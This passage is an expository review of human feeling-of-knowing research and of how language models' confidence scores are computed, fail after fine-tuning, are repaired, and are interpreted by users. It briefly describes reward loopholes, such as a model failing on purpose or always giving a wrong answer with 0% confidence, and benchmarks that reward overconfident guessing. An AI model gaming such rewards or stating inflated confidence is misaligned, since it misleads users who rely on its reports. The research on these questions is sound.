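
Koriat found that wrong fragments strengthen the feeling of knowing as much as right ones. The feeling can still predict whether someone knows the answer, perhaps partly because most of what comes to mind is right. Norman and colleagues note that in one of Koriat's experiments, participants reported at least two correct fragments on 72% of trials and more than two wrong ones on only 9%. If most fragments are correct, having many of them is a reasonable sign of knowing the answer.

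Norman and colleagues tested what happens when partial knowledge is less reliable. After rating their feeling of knowing, the students wrote down up to six things they knew about the answer. For a question about the lead actor in *Frasier*, "balding" or "also plays in the TV series Cheers" would count as correct. They reported an average of 1.3 items per question, of which 0.5 were correct.

Students had a stronger feeling of knowing when they reported one item than when they reported none, whether the item was right or wrong. The feeling was stronger still when they reported more correct items, but not when they reported more wrong ones. The ratings predicted recognition only on questions where the student had reported something correct, with an AUROC of 0.59. On the other questions it was 0.51, no better than chance. A wrong idea therefore seems to strengthen the feeling without making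 it predictive. The study analysed only 25 students, and even 0.59 is weak discrimination.

Things that have nothing to do with the question can also strengthen the feeling of knowing. Hanczakowski, Zawadzka and colleagues (2016), in *Metamemory in a Familiar Place*, had 42 students learn 60 pairs of words, each printed over a photograph of a landscape, building or animal. At the test, the students saw one word from each pair and tried to recall the other. The background was either the original photograph, one from a different pair, or a new one. When the students couldn't recall the word, they estimated the probability that they would recognise it among six options.

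The students gave higher estimates with a photograph from a different pair than with a new one, even though neither could help them find the word. Their estimates were higher still with the original photograph, but they were no more accurate in either case. Familiar photographs also made the students spend longer on searches that failed.

### When to give up a search

Callaway, Griffiths and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal Metacognitive Control of Memory Recall*, worked out how long a person should search their memory before giving up. In their model, a search makes uneven progress towards recall. Progress z after t steps is

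z(t) = z(t − 1) + x(t),

where x(t) is a random amount whose average is the strength of the memory. The person recalls the answer once z reaches a threshold, which the researchers set at 1. The person doesn't know how strong the memory is, and has to estimate it from the progress so far:

estimated strength = (z/σ² + μ₀/σ₀²) ÷ (t/σ² + 1/σ₀²)

Here σ² is the variance of the random steps, and μ₀ and σ₀² are the mean and variance of the memory strengths the person expects before starting. If these expectations are vague, the estimate is close to z/t, the average rate of progress. Callaway and colleagues treat this changing estimate as the feeling of knowing.

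The person should keep searching as long as the probability of recall times the value of recall exceeds the expected effort of searching. Both the probability and the effort depend on when the person would later give up, so the researchers solved the problem backwards from the final moment of the search.

A rough calculation with the values they fitted to their data shows how the estimate affects the decision. Each step lasts a tenth of a second and costs the equivalent of 0.024 cents, and recalling the word earns 3 cents. Suppose a person has got a fifth of the way to recall. If this took half a second, the estimated strength is 0.036 per step. At that rate the word should arrive in another 2.2 seconds, at a cost of about half a cent, so the person should continue. If it took three seconds, the estimated strength is only 0.0065. The word would then take another 12.3 seconds and cost nearly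 3 cents, about as much as it earns, so the person should give up. (The full model also allows for random variation and for the option of stopping later.)

The model predicts that people will recall strong memories faster than weak ones but, when recall fails, will search longer for the strong ones before giving up. This is because people soon notice when they are making no progress on a very weak memory, whereas a stronger one produces enough signs of progress to justify continuing for a while, even if they never recall the word.

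Earlier studies found that people search longer when they report a stronger feeling of knowing. But in many of those studies, people gave their ratings after the search, so a long search could have made them think they nearly knew the answer. To avoid this problem, Callaway and colleagues measured beforehand how well people knew each word. They analysed data from 506 people, who saw 40 pictures with a word on each and then tried twice to recall every word. In the final round, a correct word earned 3 cents and a wrong one cost 1 cent. Participants could skip a picture without penalty, and earned a small bonus for speed whatever they did.

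People took about 0.4 seconds longer to skip a picture if they had recalled its word on both earlier attempts than if they had never recalled it, but they were about a second faster when they did recall the word. Since the earlier attempts came first, long searches in the final round can't have caused the difference. A version of the model in which people gave up at random times couldn't reproduce the longer searches for better-known words. In a second experiment, with two pictures to choose between, people prioritized the word they knew better.

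The experiments support the idea that people use a sense of progress to decide when to stop, but they don't establish where that sense comes from. For simplicity, Callaway and colleagues assume in their model that people can observe their progress directly. This is close to Koriat's view, but they say they don't mean it as a claim about how memory works.

### Looking for the answer elsewhere

*When familiarity not novelty motivates information-seeking behaviour* (Brooks, Whitehead and Köhler, 2023) examined which answers people want to see when they can't recall them. In an earlier study from the same laboratory, people studied faces with names and later failed to recall some of the names. When they could reveal only a limited number of names, they more often chose those for which they had a strong feeling of knowing. They also preferred names they had studied and forgotten to names they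 had never seen.

The 2023 study looked for the cause of this preference. In the first experiment, 113 people studied 52 faces with names and then saw those faces mixed with new ones. Some tried to recall each name before judging their memory, while others judged it without trying to recall the name. All then chose between seeing the name of a face they had studied and the name of a new face. The failed attempt at recall was critical to the preference for studied faces.

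In the third experiment, participants typed a name for every face and rated their confidence in it. Their preference for looking up studied faces was strongest when their confidence was moderate. If they had only wanted to correct mistakes, they should have been most eager to see the names they were least sure of. Brooks and colleagues interpret their findings using theories in which curiosity comes from gaps in knowledge, including one in which it peaks when a gap seems small enough to close. The two-threshold rule from the previous section also puts most checks in the middle range of confidence, but it does so because someone can reject a very doubtful answer with little expected loss.

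These participants chose which name to see, so the results don't show whether they would have bothered to look anything up in everyday life. The study was also about curiosity for information with no direct use. A person checking a dose has a practical reason to look it up, which could easily outweigh curiosity.

A similar pattern appears when people decide how long to study. Nelson and Narens report that after people failed to recall some answers, they spent more time studying the ones they felt they knew. When people planned their study time before any learning, however, they gave the most time to the items they expected to find hard. Both relationships were fairly weak, so other factors must also have influenced how people divided their time.

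### Why confidence can shorten or prolong a search

Confidence is a judgement about whether an answer already produced is right, so low confidence is a reason to check it. The feeling of knowing is a judgement about whether an answer that hasn't come to mind is in memory. When that feeling is strong, it is a reason to keep searching, because more searching is likely to find the answer.

Let p be the probability that more searching will produce the answer, V the value of having it, and s the cost of the search. Searching is worthwhile when

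pV > s.

The earlier rule for checking an answer, (1 − q)L > c, depends instead on the chance that the answer is wrong. Suppose having the answer is worth 10, using a wrong one loses 10, and each search or check takes effort worth 2. A person with no answer should keep searching if the chance of success is above 20%. A person who has an answer should check it if their confidence is below 80%. A 90% feeling of knowing therefore justifies searching when no answer has come to mind, but once one has, 90% confidence in it is too high to justify a check.

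Nelson, Gerler and Narens (1984) found that when people gave no answer, those with a stronger feeling of knowing had searched for longer before giving up. When people guessed wrongly, the relationship disappeared or reversed. Someone who has found an answer they are willing to give has less reason to keep searching, however strong their feeling of knowing.

Confidence in an answer and the feeling of knowing can also differ on a single question. Nelson and Narens describe a person who thinks of two plausible answers and may give only one. The person may have little confidence in their choice because the other answer seems just as likely. If they then find out that their choice was wrong, they may have a strong feeling of knowing, because the remaining answer must be right. This may be why people in one of Nelson and Narens's experiments, when tested a second time, correctly answered 29% of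 the questions they had first answered wrongly, but 5% of those they had left blank.

A source can supply an answer whether or not the person has it in memory, so a strong feeling of knowing makes it more attractive to keep trying to remember but doesn't make looking the answer up more useful. If people only wanted to get the answer with the least effort, the feeling should therefore delay looking things up. Brooks and colleagues' participants had already tried to remember, and by then a strong feeling of knowing made them more inclined to seek the answer. A person could easily do both, putting off a search while a name seems about to come back and then looking up that name before any other.

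### Judging someone else's confidence

Some of this applies to a person reading a chatbot's answer. The rule for when to check is the same whether the confidence is the reader's own or stated by the chatbot. A reader in a hurry may accept an answer with a stated confidence of 85% that they would have checked if they had more time.

Readers also have their own sense of what they know. Hanczakowski and colleagues describe their earlier work, in which people decided which of two faces they had seen before. A familiar background photograph made people more confident in their decisions but no more accurate. The same effect may apply to a chatbot's answer. If the name of an antibiotic is familiar, someone who has never known the dose might think "500 mg every eight hours" looks right and see no need to check the leaflet, whatever the stated confidence.

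People can judge their own answers in ways they can't judge a chatbot's. In the final round of the first experiment by Callaway and colleagues, the lowest-confidence answers were right 15.9% of the time and the highest-confidence answers 94.9%. People remembering a word can notice how quickly it came, what else came to mind with it and whether another word seemed just as likely. Someone reading a chatbot's "85% confident" has none of these cues. Unless the chatbot shows more of its working, they have only the figure, their own knowledge of the subject, and what they have learned about how reliable the chatbot's figures are. Whether a language model has anything like a feeling of knowing is a separate question.

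The feeling of knowing may also matter less when a chatbot answers first. In the experiments on memory, people kept searching because they had a question and no answer. A chatbot usually supplies an answer at once, so the reader already has something to be confident in, and that confidence favours stopping. If people become curious about half-known facts because they tried and failed to remember them, as Brooks and colleagues found with names, someone who asks the chatbot without first trying to remember may be less inclined to look further.

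## Where a language model's stated confidence comes from

The "85% confident" under a chatbot's answer could come from any of several methods. A developer can compute it from the probabilities of the words in the answer, from how often the model gives the same answer when asked again, or from a classifier that reads the model's internal activations. The developer can also ask the model for a number. These methods go wrong in different ways, and a reader can't tell from the figure which one produced it.

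### Token probabilities

Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, combine the probabilities that a model gave to an answer's n tokens (words or pieces of words) into one score:

score = exp[(1/n) × Σ log p(token | question and earlier tokens)]

This is the geometric mean of the token probabilities. Without the division by n, long answers would score lower than short ones simply because they have more tokens.

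The score takes almost no extra computation, because the model already calculates the probabilities as it writes. But a developer needs access to them, and *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) notes that companies often restrict this access.

Averaging can also hide a low probability on the one token that matters. Suppose a reply about a dose has ten tokens. Nine have a probability of 0.99, and the tenth, the amount, has a probability of 0.40. The score for the whole reply is still 0.90.

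Even the probability of the amount alone isn't the probability that the dose is right, partly because a model can divide its probability among several ways of writing the same dose. If "500 mg" has a probability of 0.45, "500 milligrams" 0.30 and "half a gram" 0.20, the dose has a total probability of 0.95, but no single wording has more than 0.45.

One reason a model can give a false answer a high probability is that it learns to predict text, and people often write things that are false. If many web pages named Sydney as the capital of Australia, a model trained on them could give "Sydney" a high probability, and that probability would accurately predict what people write. Later training can move the probabilities further from the truth, and ffrench-Constant and colleagues cite evidence that training on human feedback distorts them.

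### Agreement among repeated answers

A developer can instead ask the same question many times, with some randomness in the wording, and count how often the answers agree. Yeh and colleagues group the answers by meaning and use the share in the largest group as the confidence. If 17 of 20 answers give 500 mg, including any that say "half a gram", the confidence is 85%.

This method works with any chatbot because it needs only the text of the answers. It takes a lot of computation, though, because the model has to write many answers instead of one, and usually another model has to compare them.

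Agreement between repeated answers misses mistakes that the model makes consistently. Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models*, took 16 answers to each of 5,000 trivia questions and found 1,149 questions on which all 16 were wrong. On 840 of these, no single answer appeared in more than about a fifth of the attempts, so low agreement would have exposed the problem. On 31, the model gave the same wrong answer at least four-fifths of the time, so an agreement score would have been high.

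Using several companies' models doesn't fully solve this. Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, asked models from six companies 41 questions about a collection of financial documents. The models tended to fail on the same questions, with an average pairwise correlation of 0.43, or 0.21 under a revised marking scheme. The size of the overlap is therefore uncertain, but agreement between two models is still weaker evidence than agreement between two independent sources.

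### Classifiers on internal activations

As a model processes text, it produces large sets of numbers called activations. Researchers can record these while the model responds to questions with known answers, then train a small classifier to predict from the activations whether the model will be right. Once trained, the classifier adds little computation per answer and doesn't require the model to write anything extra.

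Training the classifier requires questions with known answers and access to the model's internals, which outsiders don't have for most commercial models. The classifier may stop working well if the developer updates the model. It might also learn only that some kinds of question are hard. Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026) warn in *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* that a confidence signal can become more reliable by tracking question difficulty, which doesn't show that the signal reflects what the model knows. Such a signal could mark all answers about rare drugs as doubtful without helping anyone decide which of them to check.

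### Verbalised confidence

The simplest way to get a model's confidence is to ask for it. ffrench-Constant and colleagues ended each multiple-choice question by telling the model to return a letter and a probability from 0 to 100. This takes one response and works with any chatbot.

A model generates its stated confidence as text, like the rest of its answer, and ffrench-Constant and colleagues caution that this number may partly reflect how the model follows instructions or how the prompt frames the request. In *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), one prompt defines 95 to 100 as "Absolutely certain", and another has the model look for reasons it might be wrong before giving a high score. When judging other texts with these prompts, newer GPT, Claude and Gemini models gave verdicts more consistent with their stated confidence than older models did, though a consistent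 verdict can still be wrong.

### How learning new facts affects self-judgement

Fu and colleagues mostly study a method that combines asking with token probabilities. They ask the model "Can you answer this question correctly?" and compute

J = P(yes) ÷ [P(yes) + P(no)]

from the probabilities of the two replies. If "yes" has a probability of 0.6 and "no" 0.2, J is 0.75. The researchers call this a functional feeling of knowing because, like the human kind, it is a judgement about an answer not yet given. They don't claim that the model experiences anything.

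They count J above 0.5 as a "yes", which allows two kinds of error. An illusion is a "yes" on a question the model gets wrong, and an omission is a "no" on a question it gets right. The illusion rate is the share of wrong answers that got a "yes", and the omission rate is the share of right answers that got a "no".

Companies often train a finished model further to keep its knowledge up to date. Fu and colleagues trained seven open models on the answers to trivia questions and tested them on other trivia questions. Accuracy rose in all seven, but the AUROC of J fell in six.

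| Model | Accuracy before | Change (points) | AUROC before | Change | Change in illusion rate (points) | Change in omission rate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 20% | +2 | 0.519 | −0.016 | −27 | +13 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 35% | +6 | 0.529 | −0.035 | +6 | −2 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 39% | +12 | 0.739 | −0.220 | +10 | +18 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 53% | +7 | 0.724 | −0.042 | −15 | +19 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 66% | +6 | 0.762 | +0.004 | +9 | −4 |
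| Qwen2.5-32B | 68% | +4 | 0.819 | −0.026 | +11 | 0 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 74% | +2 | 0.672 | −0.038 | −11 | +9 |

The drop was small in most models but severe in Qwen2.5-3B, whose AUROC ended at 0.519, close to chance. Its illusion rate rose from 8% to 18% and its omission rate from 68% to 86%. Out of every 100 questions, J was on the wrong side of 0.5 for about 31 before the training and 53 after it, even though the model answered 12 more correctly after the training. A system that looked things up whenever J was low would have made many needless searches.

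Other confidence measures had the same problem. In a separate experiment, Fu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B so heavily on trivia answers that its accuracy on new questions fell from 67% to 55%. The AUROC of token probability fell from 0.730 to 0.541. After the training, agreement by meaning reached only 0.567, and verbalised confidence at most 0.529.

A possible explanation is that facts and judgements about them depend on different parts of the model. The researchers scrambled the subject of each question, then restored the model's activations one layer at a time to see which layers brought back the original yes-or-no judgement. Restoring activations about two-thirds of the way through the model had the strongest effect, whereas earlier work had located factual associations about a third of the way through. Training on facts changed the earlier layers more, and training on judgements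 changed the later ones more. The researchers caution that the locations depend on the prompt and on how they intervened.

### Repairing the judgement

Training the models on yes-or-no judgements after training them on the facts was enough to bring the AUROC back above its original level in all seven, and they kept most of their gains in accuracy. Fu and colleagues also developed a more elaborate three-stage repair.

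The researchers first teach the model facts in a way that disturbs it less. The model writes its own answer, such as "I think the author was Charlotte Brontë" for *Pride and Prejudice*, and the researchers replace only the wrong name with Jane Austen. They train the model only on the corrected words and save copies of it during training.

In the next stage they train a small add-on to predict whether each saved copy can answer each question. A later copy may correctly answer a question that an earlier copy got wrong, so the add-on can't succeed by memorising which questions are easy. The last stage uses reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good outputs. The model writes some reasoning, says "yes" or "no" to whether it can answer, and then either answers or explains why it can't. On a question it should be able to answer, a correct answer earns 2 points and a "no" loses 1. On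 a question it shouldn't be able to answer, a "yes" followed by a wrong answer loses 2 points, while a "no" with a valid explanation earns 0.5.

| Stage (Qwen2.5-7B, new questions) | Accuracy | AUROC | Illusion rate | Omission rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 67.2% | 0.688 | 68.3% | 12.2% |
| After teaching facts | 67.9% | 0.603 | 60.1% | 28.3% |
| After training the add-on | 69.9% | 0.770 | 47.8% | 18.7% |
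| After reinforcement learning | 69.2% | 0.809 | 43.2% | 18.4% |

The repaired model discriminates much better than the original, but J is still above 0.5 on 43% of the questions it gets wrong. An existing method that trains a model to report its confidence reached an AUROC of 0.810 on the original model, so the repair is mainly useful when the model's knowledge changes. The repair also needs to be repeated as the model learns new facts. When the researchers taught facts in three rounds and kept the add-on from the first, its AUROC fell from 0.798 to 0.754 and its illusion rate rose from 46% to 75%. Retraining the add-on each round kept the AUROC near 0.80.

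These experiments used small, open models and tested the full repair mostly on one model with 7 billion parameters, using short trivia questions. In two older LLaMA-2 models, J stayed at chance even after training on judgements. The results show that a confidence signal can fail to match a model's knowledge, but they don't establish how often this happens in the much larger models that companies now sell.

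When Fu and colleagues put an incorrect but related sentence before each question, the trained model's average J also rose, from 0.599 to 0.772, while accuracy fell from 40.8% to 39.7%. Wrong fragments similarly strengthen the feeling of knowing in people. Unrelated words lowered J to 0.184, although accuracy rose slightly. A user who pastes an unreliable article into a chat could therefore make the model more confident but no more accurate.

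### Whether hedging words track internal confidence

Chatbots often express doubt in words instead of numbers. In *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, Liu and Cohan (2026) tested whether models use each hedge at a consistent level of internal confidence, even if a human reader would assume a different level. For example, a model might write "perhaps" whenever it is quite sure, and a reader could learn to allow for that.

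The researchers gave 13 models questions from 11 datasets and told them to use at most one hedge per sentence when uncertain. To measure the model's internal confidence in a sentence s, they collected K more answers to the same question and calculated

confidence(s) = 1 − (number of answers that contradict s) ÷ K.

They then averaged this over all the sentences with a particular hedge. For example, if the sentences with "I think" averaged 0.8 on one dataset, the model's level for "I think" on that dataset was 0.8.

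When the researchers used these levels to predict a model's confidence in new sentences from the same dataset, the average error ranged from 0.08 to 0.16 across models. On a different dataset, it ranged from 0.12 to 0.29. For GPT-5, the error rose from 0.11 to 0.26, so a reader who had learned what its "probably" meant in one subject could easily misjudge it in another.

The internal confidence levels for different hedges were also close together. In Gemini 3.1 Pro, their spread within a dataset was only about 8% of their average. Most models seemed to rank their hedges in a similar order across datasets largely because Liu and Cohan included unhedged sentences in the ranking. Without these, the correlation between rankings fell from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B and from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Whether a model hedges is therefore more informative than which hedge it chooses. Even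 an unhedged sentence may be wrong, since the researchers measured internal confidence by agreement, which is high when a model keeps making the same mistake.

Yeh and colleagues tried to fix the wording after the model had answered. Their system estimates the confidence of an answer, corrects the estimate using past results, and finds hedges that express the corrected level. A language model then rewrites the answer with those hedges. Across five open models and three sets of questions, the system reduced calibration error by up to 58% on questions similar to those used for the correction. Language models judged how confident each phrase sounded, so human readers might interpret the rewritten answers differently.

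### Calibration of leading models in 2026

Recent tests of verbalised confidence use different questions and measures, so their numbers aren't comparable with one another.

| Questions | Date | Measure | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert exam | February 2026 | Root-mean-square calibration error, in points | GPT-5 Pro: 49 | Claude Opus 4.6: 46 | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview: 50 |
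| Gaps in proofs | May 2026 | Expected calibration error | GPT-5.2: 0.12 | Claude Opus 4.5: 0.13 | Gemini 3.1: 0.12 |
| Multiple choice | July 2026 | Brier score | GPT-5: 0.117 | Claude Opus 4.6: 0.103 | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview: 0.103 |
| Charts | September 2026 | Average confidence minus accuracy, in points | GPT-5.6-sol: +0.8 | Fable 5: −7.8 | Gemini 3.1 Pro: +13.5 |

The exam figures come from *Humanity's Last Exam*, an encyclopedia article about a test of very difficult academic questions. Calibration error is calculated by squaring the gaps between confidence and accuracy before averaging them, so large gaps count more. Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* is the test's leaderboard, and its latest notice is from September 2026. The most accurate model listed there gets 54.8% of questions right, with a calibration error of 39. When the test came out in early 2025, models got less than 10%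 right and had calibration errors above 80.

The exam exaggerates how overconfident models are in ordinary use, because its makers kept only questions that several leading models had failed. Some of its official answers may also be wrong, which would make a model that confidently gave the correct answer look overconfident. The encyclopedia article describes a 2025 investigation that estimated that around 30% of the official answers to text-only chemistry and biology questions were wrong.

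*Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) found that none of the models it tested on proofs was well calibrated overall. But GPT-5.2's error was only 0.008 at its highest level of confidence, so a user could reasonably have skipped checking those answers.

The multiple-choice figures are from ffrench-Constant and colleagues, who used the Brier score, the average of (p − y)², where p is the stated probability and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better, and someone who guessed among four options and always stated 25% would score 0.1875. Five of the 15 models did worse, including Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite at 0.367. The one human tester, who had internet access and a minute per question, scored 0.105. The Brier score depends on accuracy and discrimination as well as calibration, so the chatbot in the earlier example that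 was right 60% of the time and always displayed 60% would score 0.24 despite its perfect calibration.

Sánchez reported GPT-5.6-sol's results on questions about charts and financial documents. The model's average confidence was about 98% on both, although the document questions were harder. It answered 97.1% of the chart questions correctly, so it looks almost perfectly calibrated there, but it answered only 82.9% of the document questions correctly, even when it received just the documents it needed.

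GPT-5.6-sol gave all 123 of its answers on the documents a confidence of 90% or above, so a user who checks only answers below 90% would check none of them and miss all 21 errors. Fable 5 gave 26 of its 123 answers a confidence below 90%, and the same user would catch 8 of its 13 errors by checking those.

The document test had only 41 questions, each asked three times. Its automatic marking was too strict and could reject "$8.4M" where the expected answer was "$8.4 million", which makes models look more overconfident than they are. When the models had to find the right documents in a larger collection, 72% of the wrong answers from the six companies' models had a stated confidence of at least 80%, but this fell to about 50% under the revised marking.

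### Rewarding guesses and rewarding calibration

Overconfidence may come partly from how developers score answers. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn 0. A model with a 10% chance of being right then averages 0.1 points by guessing and 0 by saying "I don't know". *AA-Omniscience* (2025) argues that most benchmarks reward guessing this way and so reinforce overconfidence during post-training, the stage after a model has learned to predict text.

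If a wrong answer instead loses k points, guessing pays only when the chance q of being right satisfies

q − k(1 − q) > 0, or equivalently q > k/(1 + k).

With k = 1, the model should answer only when it is more than 50% likely to be right. Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* uses a score of this kind, with no penalty for refusing. It lists Claude Fable 5.2 as the most accurate model on the same knowledge test, at 79%, and Gemini 4 Carbon as the one with the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%. A model with a low rate seldom guesses wrongly, but it may still be poorly calibrated.

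Training a model to state calibrated confidence requires a reward that depends on the number it states. The Brier score works as a penalty because stating the true probability minimises it on average. For an answer with a 70% chance of being right, stating 70% gives an expected penalty of 0.21, while stating 99% gives 0.29. If this penalty is used on its own, a model could avoid it entirely by always giving an obviously wrong answer with 0% confidence.

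Park and colleagues designed their reward to close a similar loophole. They asked models each trivia question in one conversation and whether they knew the answer in another. A model earned 1 point for a right answer and 1 point for a "yes" or "no" that matched whether its answer was right. Failing on purpose and saying "no" earned 1 point, the same as answering correctly and saying "no", while answering correctly and saying "yes" earned 2, so a model had nothing to gain by failing. To train the models, the researchers made many copies with small random changes, scored each copy, and shifted the original towards the changes that scored higher.

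They measured discrimination by

d′ = Φ⁻¹(share of right answers with a "yes") − Φ⁻¹(share of wrong answers with a "yes"),

where Φ⁻¹ converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve. A score of 0 is chance, and the researchers treat 1 as moderate. Qwen2.5-3B improved from 0.29 to 1.02, and its accuracy rose from 36% to 51%. The other four small models also ended between 0.89 and 0.94. The gains carried over to other question sets and languages, and to invented facts that the researchers had taught a model beforehand.

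Without this training, GPT 5.2 scored 0.94, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.95 and Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.68. Gemini's "yes" or "no" matched its accuracy on 90.7% of questions, compared with 92.7% if it had always answered "yes".

The small models remained less reliable than the large ones even after their discrimination improved. After training, Qwen2.5-3B got 30% of the questions to which it had said "yes" wrong, down from 54%. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 the figure was 4%, because it knew far more of the answers. A user who checked only the answers marked "no" would miss about 15 errors per 100 questions with the small model and about 4 with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

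## How users interpret an AI system's confidence

A reader who sees "85% confident" under a chatbot's answer has to guess what the number means, and that guess affects whether they think the answer needs checking.

### Four readings of one percentage

Warren and colleagues interviewed eight people in the United States, aged 16 to 29, who used AI tools every week or every day. They showed them the mock-ups of a chat about a medicine and asked what they thought the confidence ratings were based on. All eight wanted to know how confident a chatbot was, but they had different ideas of what confidence meant. Applied to the antibiotic dose, their readings would have these implications:

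| What the reader thinks 85% means | What this implies about the dose |
|---|---|
| The chance that the answer is right | It has a 15% chance of being wrong |
| The share of the answer that is right | It could be in the 15% of the reply that is wrong |
| How far the answer agrees with its source | It may not match the source, or the source may be wrong |
| The chatbot has already checked the answer | It needs no further checking |

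Only the first reading matches what researchers mean by calibrated confidence. Several participants switched between readings during a single interview.

One participant said that if a chatbot was very confident, "you double-checked, you verified. So I wouldn't need to do that". This interpretation discourages checking because a second check is useful only if the first one missed something. Suppose a wrong dose would be 20 times as bad as the trouble of opening the leaflet. A reader who thinks the dose has a 15% chance of being wrong should open the leaflet, because the expected harm from not checking is 0.15 × 20 = 3 times that trouble. Another reader, who assumes the chatbot has already consulted the leaflet and corrected nine out of ten such errors, would put the risk at 1.5% and the expected harm at only 0.3 times the trouble, so a second look seems like a waste of time.

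The second reader's reasoning is sound, but the assumption is probably false. The usual ways of producing an 85% don't require outside evidence. Some chatbots do run a search before answering, but the reader can't tell from the percentage whether this one did.

Warren and colleagues expect people who read confidence this way to check too little, but didn't test it. Other participants used confidence to decide when to check, and one said it could show "how much research I should put in myself". That participant wanted 100% confidence for anything affecting his health, which a well-calibrated chatbot could rarely offer.

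### What users say they do

Warren and colleagues also surveyed 1,000 American adults who used an AI chatbot at least once a month. Of these, 94.7% said they verified answers some of the time, 3.9% said never, and 1.4% said always. The 94.7% includes everyone between "never" and "always", so it doesn't show how many answers people check.

The most common methods of checking a chatbot's answers were searching online, reading the sources the chatbot gave, and seeing what other people had said about the topic. Comparing several chatbots and asking the chatbot for a confidence rating were among the least common. Yet 79% of respondents thought it important to know when a chatbot wasn't confident about health or medical advice, and 59% thought so for everyday matters such as recipes.

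These answers are compatible if people want a warning but don't think to ask for one. They may also realise that a chatbot's rating of its own answer isn't independent evidence. The survey question was about requesting a rating, so the results don't show whether people ignore ratings that appear automatically.

Respondents could choose more than one reason for double-checking. The most common was to make sure the information was accurate for their own use (58.5%), and 38.9% said they checked when the subject was important or the stakes were high. Respondents were divided on the statement "I don't fact-check AI responses unless the information seems obviously false", averaging 3.12 on a five-point agreement scale. People who follow this rule will miss plausible errors, such as a wrong dose that is within the range they expect.

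### A small effect on perceived accuracy

In the largest part of the study, Warren and colleagues showed 5,151 American adults a screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about caring for a snake plant, calculating an acceleration, or dosing labetalol, a medicine for high blood pressure. Some participants saw a correct answer and others saw a wrong one. The wrong labetalol answer gave a starting dose of 500 mg twice a day instead of 100 mg.

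The researchers also varied what accompanied the answer. Some participants saw a high or low confidence label, the same label in a more prominent bubble, or a percentage (85% or 30%). Others saw icons for sources, icons with a sentence expressing confidence or doubt, or nothing extra.

The researchers assigned confidence levels at random, so the levels gave no information about whether an answer was correct. Participants who saw high confidence still rated the answer's accuracy at 3.77 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.62 for those who saw low confidence. This gap is only about a sixth of the standard deviation of the ratings, but it is about as large as the gap between correct answers (3.77) and wrong ones (3.62), which participants were not very good at telling apart.

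People also did not take low confidence to mean that an answer was probably wrong. On this scale, 3 means "partially accurate" and 4 means "mostly accurate", so the average low-confidence answer still seemed fairly good. Taken literally, a confidence of 30% means the answer is more likely to be wrong than right.

Medical answers got slightly lower accuracy ratings than the others, regardless of the display. Warren and colleagues suggest that confidence indicators may work less well for medical questions. But their analysis of perceived accuracy doesn't support this, because the difference in ratings between high and low confidence didn't vary reliably with the topic.

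Most interviewees had preferred percentages to labels because numbers seemed more exact. In the experiment, however, participants initially trusted the chatbot least when it displayed a percentage. Their trust was reliably lower than with a plain label or source icons, though the differences were small. Lower trust may be appropriate when many of the answers are wrong.

These results are about perceptions, not checking. Participants looked at a single static image, with no links to open and no decision to make. Villavicencio and colleagues did log what participants opened, and found fewer clicks and searches with one of their uncertainty displays.

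### Trust after an error

Warren and colleagues then told participants whether the answer was right and asked about trust again. On the five-point scale, trust rose by an average of 0.45 when the answer was right and fell by 1.42 when it was wrong. Averaged over right and wrong answers, trust fell by 0.57 among people who had seen high confidence and by 0.41 among those who had seen low confidence.

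The researchers conclude that confident errors are particularly damaging to trust, perhaps because a high rating leads users to expect a correct answer. The people they interviewed had similarly predicted that low confidence in a correct answer would be confusing but acceptable, while high confidence in a wrong one would put them off using the system.

The extra loss of trust may partly reflect a higher starting point, since people generally viewed high-confidence answers more favourably before learning whether they were correct. Correctness had a much larger effect than confidence. The change in trust differed by 1.87 points between right and wrong answers, about 12 times the difference between high- and low-confidence answers.

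Everyone in the experiment found out whether the answer was right. In everyday use, a person who accepts a wrong answer without checking may never discover the mistake, and so has no reason to lose trust. People who already check a chatbot's answers are therefore the most likely to learn that its confidence is misleading.

### Longer explanations

People also judge how reliable an answer is when it comes with no number or hedge. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024), participants read a question with a language model's answer and explanation, and estimated the probability that the answer was right. They didn't see the model's own confidence, which the researchers had computed from its token probabilities.

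They then tested explanations that began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", and estimated what would happen if this wording matched the model's confidence. The table compares the model's confidence with people's estimates. Lower calibration error and higher AUROC are better.

| Model | Measure | Model's own confidence | People, ordinary explanations | People, matched wording |
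|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Calibration error | 0.104 | 0.264 | 0.150 |
| | AUROC | 0.751 | 0.589 | 0.694 |
| PaLM2 | Calibration error | 0.154 | 0.291 | 0.225 |
| | AUROC | 0.746 | 0.602 | 0.652 |
| GPT-4o | Calibration error | 0.141 | 0.165 | 0.111 |
| | AUROC | 0.781 | 0.593 | 0.689 |

From ordinary explanations, people could barely tell right answers from wrong ones, although the models' token probabilities separated them fairly well. People also tended to overestimate how often the models were right, partly because the researchers chose questions with a wide range of model confidence, which made the set harder than usual. GPT-4o got 63% of its selected questions right, compared with 85% of the larger set they came from. The models are old, so the size of the gap may differ today.

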